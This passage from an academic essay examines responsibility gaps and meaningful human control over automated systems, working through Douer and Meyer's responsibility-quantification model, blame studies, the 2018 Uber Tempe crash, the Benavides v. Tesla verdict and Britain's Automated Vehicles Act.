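- Blame can be indirect. In a factory where safety officers failed to install a protective measure, the machine operators have an excuse when a worker gets hurt, but the safety officers don't.
- Philosophers imagine a human in the machine's place and ask how much blame that human would deserve. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

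The charge of contradiction depends on the link between "fitting" and "a reason to attribute". A defender of responsibility gaps could reject that link. An apology from a man who has died would be fitting, but he can't give one, and his victims may still feel that something is missing. *Responsibility gaps* avoids the contradiction by defining a gap differently, as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and the amount we should attribute according to robust intuitions. The second amount can be larger than the first without contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that many of these intuitions come from the misleading comparison with a human wrongdoer, which seems to be their stronger argument.

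They would replace the responsibility gap with the control gap, which exists when the causal control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Agents include people, machines and organisations. Moral control is their term for what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, and a machine imitates it by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons.

The amount of control required depends on risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A driver who has a blameless accident because the sun is in her eyes has no control gap, however bad the result. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for humans, since people forgive weaknesses in each other that they wouldn't forgive in a product. A car that is safer than the average driver could therefore still have a control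 gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that whoever enables a machine to act, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators, has a duty to close its control gaps. They can do this in four ways:

- They could turn the machine into a full moral agent, if that is possible.
- They could give its operators meaningful human control, so that people and machine together imitate moral control.
- They could add safety barriers, which reduce the risk and therefore the control required.
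- They could restrict where the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

If they fail in this duty, they are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for any accident it causes. This is more practical than looking for someone to blame after a crash, because an inspector can find a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But a control gap is a shortage of control, so the concept mainly concerns how much control there is. Two equally safe arrangements do equally well by this test, even if different people have control.

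Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and splits it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a wrong distribution of control over an artificial agent, and the concept is meant to help with "ensuring the right distribution of control". The two concepts roughly match the questions he asked in 2022, whether we know who is responsible and whether that is the appropriate person, except that the second is now directly about control.

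### An intruder who does the job well

Imagine that Ines, a former engineer at the company that supplied the waterworks' dosing software, finds that her old password still opens the remote link. She knows the software better than anyone in the town, and she has studied water chemistry. Every night she reads the sensors and sets each dose of chlorine well, including the unusually high doses that the rules reserve for the plant's chemist. She accepts that she will deserve the blame if anyone falls ill, and she signs each change in the log. She also closes the security hole to everyone else, so that nobody less careful can get in.

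Ines has enough control over every outcome, which satisfies both the some-person and the same-person readings. There is no responsibility gap, and because her name is in the log, there is no epistemic gap either. She meets the tracing condition, since she understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The doses respond to the relevant normative reasons, which is all that tracking requires on the option Veluwenkamp prefers. There need not be a control gap, because she may expose the town to less risk than a tired night operator does. But there is a control misalignment, because the chemist ought to control the high doses and doesn't, and the town can't dismiss Ines, whom it never appointed.

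Veluwenkamp's revised tracking and tracing conditions can therefore both hold while the wrong person is in control. His footnote's requirement that the right person be in control needs separate support.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might answer that Ines's reasons are not among the relevant ones. But they count the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses an illegal weapon, so bad reasons don't disqualify a person, and Ines's reasons aren't bad. They would have to exclude her because she has no standing to set the dose. If reasons are relevant only when they come from someone with standing, tracking already contains a right-person requirement.

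A better reply for a defender of the some-person reading is that the wrong here is trespass. A burglar who waters your plants wrongs you even if the plants thrive, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of control. Trespass may fully explain what is wrong with a break-in. But suppose that Ines still works for the supplier and has the remote link under a contract clause that nobody at the town hall read closely. She breaks no rule by using it, but the town would still have reason to object to the distribution of control itself, because someone it didn't choose and can't question is deciding what goes into its water.

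It also calls for different engineering. The town needs passwords that expire when people change jobs, a record of who may set which doses, and a way for its officials to withdraw that permission. Better displays and training would not help with Ines, who already understands the system.

### What makes a person the right one

The town can't call Ines the wrong person without some idea of what would make her the right one. It could judge this on several grounds, which don't always lead to the same person.

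Requiring competence mostly rules people out. A child can't supervise a self-driving car, and a healthy, sober adult with no medical training can't check software that reads X-rays. Competence depends on the task and the moment, since a good driver is no longer competent when she is drunk. But several people will usually be competent, and Ines is one of them.

A role is more selective. The chemist is the right person because she is responsible for high doses as part of her job, and her obligations come from that job rather than from her own choosing. Baum and colleagues take this view from the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who ties role obligations to people's positions in a social structure. But one person's roles can conflict. The professor in their example may have a student who urgently needs her time on the day a funder expects a report, and her role as supervisor doesn't settle which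 comes first. An employer can also give a role to someone who can't do the work.

Some roles count because they carry legitimate authority. The chemist's position matters because the town gave it to her through a procedure that its citizens can challenge. Ines could call herself head of dosing, but the title would give her no right to set a dose. In the version with the contract, she has a role, and the town's complaint is that its officials handed over control without really deciding to.

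Consent matters most when the decision is about one person's body or property. A patient may accept one surgeon and refuse another who is equally skilled, and the surgeon they refuse may not operate. Consent is harder to use when the decision affects many people. If every resident had to approve the person who sets the chlorine level in the town's water, one household could leave everyone without clean water.

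The residents have a claim because the water affects them, but so does Ines, who may live there too. If being affected were enough to make someone the right person to set the dose, thousands of people would qualify. Being affected seems to better justify a hearing, an explanation or a way to complain.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) suggests another ground. When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, it recommends allocating responsibility according to prerequisite control and the personal benefits people expected. This rule might well assign responsibility to the company that sells the dosing software. Because the company profits from the sales, it could be fair to make it pay for accidents, but profit is no reason to let it choose the dose. The best person to pay for an outcome may therefore be the wrong person to control it. This is awkward for Veluwenkamp's definition, which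 ties control closely to responsibility.

The choice between these grounds depends on what the control is for. If it is only for safety, the town should probably offer Ines a job, but if it is for legitimacy, the town should keep the chemist and train her until she is competent.

### If many people are already responsible

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people, contrary to the assumption that they are hard to find.

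Kiener's argument concerns answerability, which is being open to a demand to explain and justify one's conduct. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she wasn't at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Since the driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, he has reason to answer to the family.

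Kiener then considers a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road. Carol wrote the software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both people had obligations to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole crash, not just half. The same reasoning extends to testers, regulators and interface designers whose work contributed. But if Carol had only written a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she wouldn't be answerable for the crash.

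If Kiener is right, it takes very little to ensure that some person is answerable. Nobody in the story of Carol and Dan needs to control the car when it crashes, or to have been able to foresee the crash. So if the only reason to want human control is that a person will then answer for harm, not much control is needed. Sparrow would probably not be satisfied, because "I did my best and failed" is an answer but leaves a war crimes court with nobody to convict. Kiener replies that where people can reliably demand answers from each other, defenders of the responsibility gap have to show why anyone needs more than that. He allows that blame is appropriate when the answers reveal a fault.

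When many people are answerable, holding all of them to account is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. The obligations Kiener describes depend partly on people's roles, so they indicate what each person should explain but not whom the victims should approach first. He suggests that people can voluntarily take responsibility, since it is then not unjust to single them out. A town could arrange this in advance by having its chemist agree, when she takes the job, to answer for every high dose, provided she also has the power to stop one. However, Kiener's condition doesn't apply to Ines's good nights at the waterworks, because nobody has been harmed.

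The size of each person's contribution might offer a less arbitrary way to choose. Kiener thinks that people are either answerable or not, but that a greater degree of responsibility can strengthen the obligation to answer and make it appropriate to approach someone first. But theories of causation differ on whose contribution is greater. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one case either bullet would have killed him, and in the other both were needed. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes more in the first case, where each bullet was enough to kill. If it means making a difference to whether it happens, each contributes more in the second, because in the first the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

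## Measuring how much a human in the loop contributes

Theories of causation disagree even about simple cases, such as two bullets hitting the same person. Dividing responsibility between a person and a machine is harder because the machine's advice affects what the person does. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Tel Aviv University engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate the person's share of the outcome, so that designers and regulators can compare systems before anyone uses them. The share measures causal responsibility, which is the person's actual effect on what happens, and not the duties of the job or blame.

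### Entropy and the formula

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after you learn Y.

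Douer and Meyer divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take between them. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selects. They define the human's responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before you know anything about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once you know everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. The model assumes no random noise inside the system, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action and 1 if they don't help predict it at all.

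The formula is simpler when an alarm advises a person who makes the final choice. If X is her choice and Y is the state of the alarm, her share is H(X | Y) / H(X).

### An operator with an alarm

Suppose an alarm sounds for 40 of every 100 readings in a control room, and an operator decides after each reading whether to shut down a pump. If she shuts it down whenever the alarm sounds and never otherwise, her choices have an entropy of 0.971 bits. But the state of the alarm fully predicts her choices, so H(X | Y), the entropy of her choices given the alarm, is 0, and so is her share of control.

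Now suppose she has a gauge that the alarm doesn't use. She shuts the pump down for 30 of the 40 alarms and 6 of the 60 quiet readings. Her choice has an entropy of 0.811 bits when the alarm sounds and 0.469 bits when it is quiet, for a weighted average of 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.606 bits. She shuts the pump down 36 times in total, so H(X) = 0.943 bits. Her share is 0.606 / 0.943, or about 64%.

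Then the company installs a better alarm. Her gauge, skill and authority stay the same, but she sensibly trusts the alarm more, so her share drops to 19%.

| Operator | Shutdowns in 40 alarms | Shutdowns in 60 quiet readings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Also uses her own gauge | 30 | 6 | 64% |
| Uses her gauge with a better alarm | 38 | 1 | 19% |
| Tosses a coin | 20 | 30 | 100% |

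The share measures how hard her choices are to predict from the alarm, not how often she overrules it (16% of cases with the old alarm and 3% with the new one). So the coin scores 100%, and an operator who always did the opposite of the alarm would score zero.

The formula requires that the probabilities stay the same over time and that a long enough record reveals them, so it doesn't directly fit an operator who is still learning or getting tired. To calculate a share in advance from the quality of the alarm and the operator, Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the alarm is, and values the possible outcomes as the alarm's designers do. They further assume that her information is correlated with the alarm's only because both reflect the actual situation.

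Under these assumptions, they prove that the human share falls as the machine gets better at telling real problems from harmless ones, and rises as the human gets better at it. They measure this ability as sensitivity, the gap between the average readings for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. In their numerical example, the share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's. If they are equally good, the share is 40% to 60%, and if they are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, because a poor machine gives the human little reason to defer to it.

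Douer and Meyer also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can contribute the same share, because the human makes the final choice in both arrangements. However, their model leaves out time. An operator on the loop who has two seconds to stop a weapon is in a much worse position than an operator in the loop whose weapon waits for her approval.

### Full authority and a share of zero

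*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of its 30 milk containers has a sensor that signals when the container is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. Flushing that container ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm was right.

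The operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. But when the alarm goes off, the container is empty 99.975% of the time. Even if the operator believes it is full, there is a 99.775% chance that it is empty, so checking costs about 748 shekels on average and flushing costs about 11. The best operator therefore always flushes, and his share of the decision is zero even though he has full authority over it.

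Douer and colleagues then described an operator who followed a false alarm and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk, and asked five employees how responsible he was. The control-room operator rated his responsibility low. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal, but they worry that companies will punish operators who were right to trust an alarm.

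The supervisor had a point, though, that the operator could have called to ask. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation includes only flushing and walking, and leaves out a phone call, which would have taken almost no effort. So the result of zero depends on which actions the analyst includes.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

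Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as factory quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which were taller on average but overlapped in height with the good ones. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Participants lost one point for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

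Half the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the other half had easier ones. Everyone worked with a weak machine, whose light was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, whose light was right 87%. Douer and Meyer calculated the ideal share in advance and measured the actual share from the students' choices. The students also answered questions about how much they had relied on the machine and how much it had contributed.

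| Student and machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest error was among weak students with a strong machine, who overestimated their own ability and contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A higher human share can therefore mean worse decisions, and a company that tried to maximise it would ship more defective goods.

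The students' sense of responsibility closely followed the measured share, but it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 students worked on the harder rectangles using two strong machines that differed only in their threshold for showing red. One showed red for nearly every defective item, but also for 65% of the good ones. The human's calculated share was 73% with this machine and 12% with the other, while the measured shares were 85% and 43%. So whoever sets an alarm's threshold partly decides how much its operator contributes. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. That is impressive for such a simple model, but it comes from six averages, and most participants were engineering students doing an easy task with immediate feedback.

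### The rare veto

An average can hide the one decision that matters. Suppose the software at the waterworks proposes a higher dose of chlorine in 500 of 1,000 cases, and the chemist follows it in all but one, when a broken sensor would have led to a poisonous dose. Her share is about 1%. The formula gives her refusal no extra weight for preventing a poisoning, because consequences affect her share only by influencing what she chooses.

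If the sensor had never failed, her measured share would have been zero, even though she would have been just as ready to refuse. Guidance control depends on that readiness, which can't be measured from records of days when the sensor worked.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the average can't be used for a single past event, and offer two other measures. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision was the person's own. It compares what she should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she would have believed from the machine alone and from her own observations alone. The second measures how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best action available.

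In their example, a machine flags an item, and the flag alone would put the chance that the item is a real signal at 72%. The operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%, and the two together put it at 8%. She overrules the machine, and the item turns out to be a signal. Her share of the information is 79%, but her decision was reasonable, so a large share doesn't imply fault. On the night of the broken sensor, the chemist's share would also be large if she refused because of something she had noticed herself. To measure that share, an inquiry would face the difficulty of reconstructing what she saw and how much she should have inferred from it.

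Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) split meaningful human control into subjective, normative and moral control, and tested measures of each on teams of humans and AI doing triage in a pandemic scenario.

### What the share can't settle

In the earlier notation, Douer and Meyer's share is a candidate for c(p, o), a person's control over an outcome, averaged over many outcomes. They argue that the share can measure meaningful human control because such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility. A share near zero is then good evidence that an approval is a formality, unless the approver is there for rare emergencies. But the share doesn't determine t, the amount of control the demand requires. A regulator who insisted on 30% would need a separate argument for that figure. Douer and Meyer write that they don't prescribe any particular way of involving humans.

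The share also can't show who ought to have control, because Ines, the intruder at the waterworks, would get the same score as the chemist if she made the same choices. The formula has one variable for the human, so it can't distinguish one operator who works every night from three who take turns, unless the analyst calculates a share for each. Designers' work counts towards the machine's side, so the zero in the cheese factory doesn't measure the control held by the engineers who chose the sensors, and it doesn't establish a responsibility gap.

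### Whom people blame

People who judge accidents don't calculate shares, and they may blame an operator for a power she never used. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame the human more for an AI's mistake if she could in theory have taken control. An override that nobody uses adds nothing to the measured share, so blame and the measured share differ here as they did in the cheese factory.

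Overseers' sense of responsibility also depends on the options they have. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI let participants choose from all six, or from only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants with a single permitted response felt less responsible than the others, even though they could have rejected it. Having two, four or six options made no difference to how responsible people felt. The restrictions improved people's decisions only when they left a single option, so people felt least responsible under the safest design. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer overseers pseudo-choices instead of real ones. They think rejecting the only permitted response was probably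 a pseudo-choice, because it could not resolve the emergency.

Blame also depends on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants on average rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. The user's blame stayed about the same when the AI also chose the goal. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of control, because a user who orders a theft also intends it.

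In another of their studies, adding a negligent developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, also found that blaming one party reduces blame for the other, in one of its three studies (628 people in total). Kiener, by contrast, holds that Carol and Dan each answer for the whole crash.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two experiments with 780 people that compare control arrangements. In the scenario, an AI triage tool wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. They rated the nurse's responsibility nearly the same whether she was in the loop or on the loop, but very differently when she was out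 of the loop. This agrees with Douer and Meyer's result that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility.

The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This had a fairly small effect on blame for the IT staff and the board, and no significant effect on blame for the nurse. A hospital that improves its system's design can therefore expect people to blame its board less, but to blame the nurse about as much as before.

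## Self-driving cars: a fatal crash and two laws that say who is in charge

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and doesn't assign blame, but its report has enough detail to work out how much control each person had.

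### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a 45 mph road. Its software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type.

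Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. So it could predict that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane only if it classified her as a pedestrian for long enough to detect her movement, and it never classified her as one.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
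|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and vehicle; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
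| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead; too late to steer; starts a one-second wait | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Wait ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber had deliberately built in the one-second wait, which it called "action suppression". The software often detected hazards that weren't there, and Uber didn't want the car to brake violently for each one. So if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the human took over. It didn't signal to the human that it was waiting. After the wait, it braked at its limit only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision had become unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

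The software clearly fails the tracking condition. Someone crossing the road is about as strong a reason to stop as there is, yet the car would have behaved much the same if a bicycle had been passing in the next lane. The scale of nearer and more remote reasons doesn't help when the software misses the reason entirely. But Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven count the people as part of the system, and Uber had put Vasquez in the car to notice what the software missed.

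### What each person could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. When police repeated the drive at 5 mph a few nights later, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

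Vasquez was not paying attention. She was looking down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one loop earlier. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said the programme was on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had first told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction.

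The NTSB also found that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It describes automation complacency, a decline in attention that gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the supervisor rarely sees it fail. Vasquez had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. An employer that gives someone this job should expect their attention to drift, and has to do something about it.

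Uber had removed most of the safeguards that might have helped. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving, because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

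Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a problem. They still found that 18 drivers had broken the ban on phones in the eleven months to February 2018.

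| Who | What they could change | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Steering and braking, at any moment | Her training covered the software's limits and people crossing away from crosswalks |
| Engineers | The one-second wait, the late alert, the Volvo's braking | The software raised false alarms and would fail in some situations |
| Managers | The number of people in the car and the checks on them | Drivers were using phones |
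| Arizona's transport officials | The conditions for testing on public roads | Little, because the state had no process for reviewing safety plans |

Only Vasquez could have saved Herzberg that night. The engineers and managers didn't know Herzberg existed, but they controlled how likely someone like her was to die. Vasquez also seems to meet the tracing condition. She had the training, the NTSB ruled out ignorance of the software as a factor, and she must have known people would hold her responsible. Even with a responsible person in place, the system was not under meaningful human control, because neither she nor the software was responding to what was on the road.

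On the right-person reading, the complaint is instead that Uber made Vasquez the person who ought to prevent collisions, then withheld the information and support she needed to do it. This looks like a case of what Veluwenkamp calls control misalignment. By December 2018 Uber had adopted some ordinary remedies. It had gone back to two people per car, installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds, left the Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second wait. It had also cut its top testing speed to 25 mph, so its report that false alarms had not increased is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

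### The human who takes the blame

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why in her letter. She sent the case back for a decision on criminal charges. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

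At the hearing the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber's procedures also required her to monitor the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on the tablet.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology. Elish's main examples are older than self-driving cars. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with a fault that management had known about for weeks. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but the control room had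 no direct indicator of the water level. Early headlines blamed human error.

Certification rules can have the same result. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules.

Elish doesn't think people always blame the nearest human. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish concludes that people are most likely to blame the nearest human straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate further. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief suggested that Uber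 was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish was working from the NTSB's preliminary findings, and the final ones make Vasquez look less like a helpless bystander. She had a working brake, a clear view and enough time to react. Blaming her seems to me only partly fair, but it is hard to call it misplaced. The idea of a crumple zone better helps explain why the blame stopped with her, even though other people had made a lapse like hers both likely and deadly.

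### How long a driver needs

The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the human to take over in others. It measures take-over time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. One analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data from four manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

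Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take far longer, so a car that allows only for the average response time will give many of the slower drivers too little time. Age, traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand all make some difference, though studies disagree about how much.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds and argue that a driver may be formally responsible for something she could not reasonably be expected to do. Their argument seems right, but the 26 seconds comes from a study of non-urgent takeovers, so it is a better guide to a planned handover at a motorway exit than to an emergency.

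An earlier version of the review by Liang and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), lists experiments that recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds' warning before they take over. Seven seconds is a common choice, although some researchers found that drivers who had been doing something else still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long. Even seven seconds' warning is hard for engineers to provide, because at 70 mph a car covers about 220 metres in that time, and the long-range radar on Uber's test car reached only 180 metres.

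Drivers may take a very long warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin, which requires monitoring the driver as well as the road.

Cars on sale can fall far short of this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations their steering systems could not handle. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane in one vehicle and 0.47 seconds before in the other.

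Drivers can also still be in danger after they take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. Their cars had driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and the drivers often took over without being asked. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The takeover didn't necessarily cause this, since the gap was already shrinking. But it means that a driver who takes control in time may still need the car's emergency braking for another second or two.

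### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appeal.

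Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to roughly $130 million. The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

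McGee's lapse was much like Vasquez's, but here the company was held partly responsible. Much of the difference is that a civil jury can split responsibility into percentages, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party with a crime. The victims' argument also extends the question of control to how the car is sold. A company that leads drivers to believe a car needs less supervision than it does has weakened their control before they start driving.

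### Britain: a driver who is not driving

Both cars relied on a human who was supposed to watch the road and step in at once. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, neither would count as self-driving. A vehicle passes the Act's test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Anyone who has to monitor a vehicle in this way is its driver, with a driver's ordinary duties. The Act also lets the government reserve terms such as "self-driving" for vehicles that have passed, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether they are self-driving.

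Once the government has authorised a vehicle, a company called the authorised self-driving entity has to ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test. This company would typically be the manufacturer or the software developer. It answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and can be fined or lose its authorisation if the vehicle drives badly.

The person in the driving seat becomes the user-in-charge while the vehicle drives itself. She has immunity from offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still be fit and licensed to drive, and she keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the vehicle. If she has to take over, the software issues a "transition demand". When the period for responding runs out, she loses the immunity and has a driver's responsibilities again.

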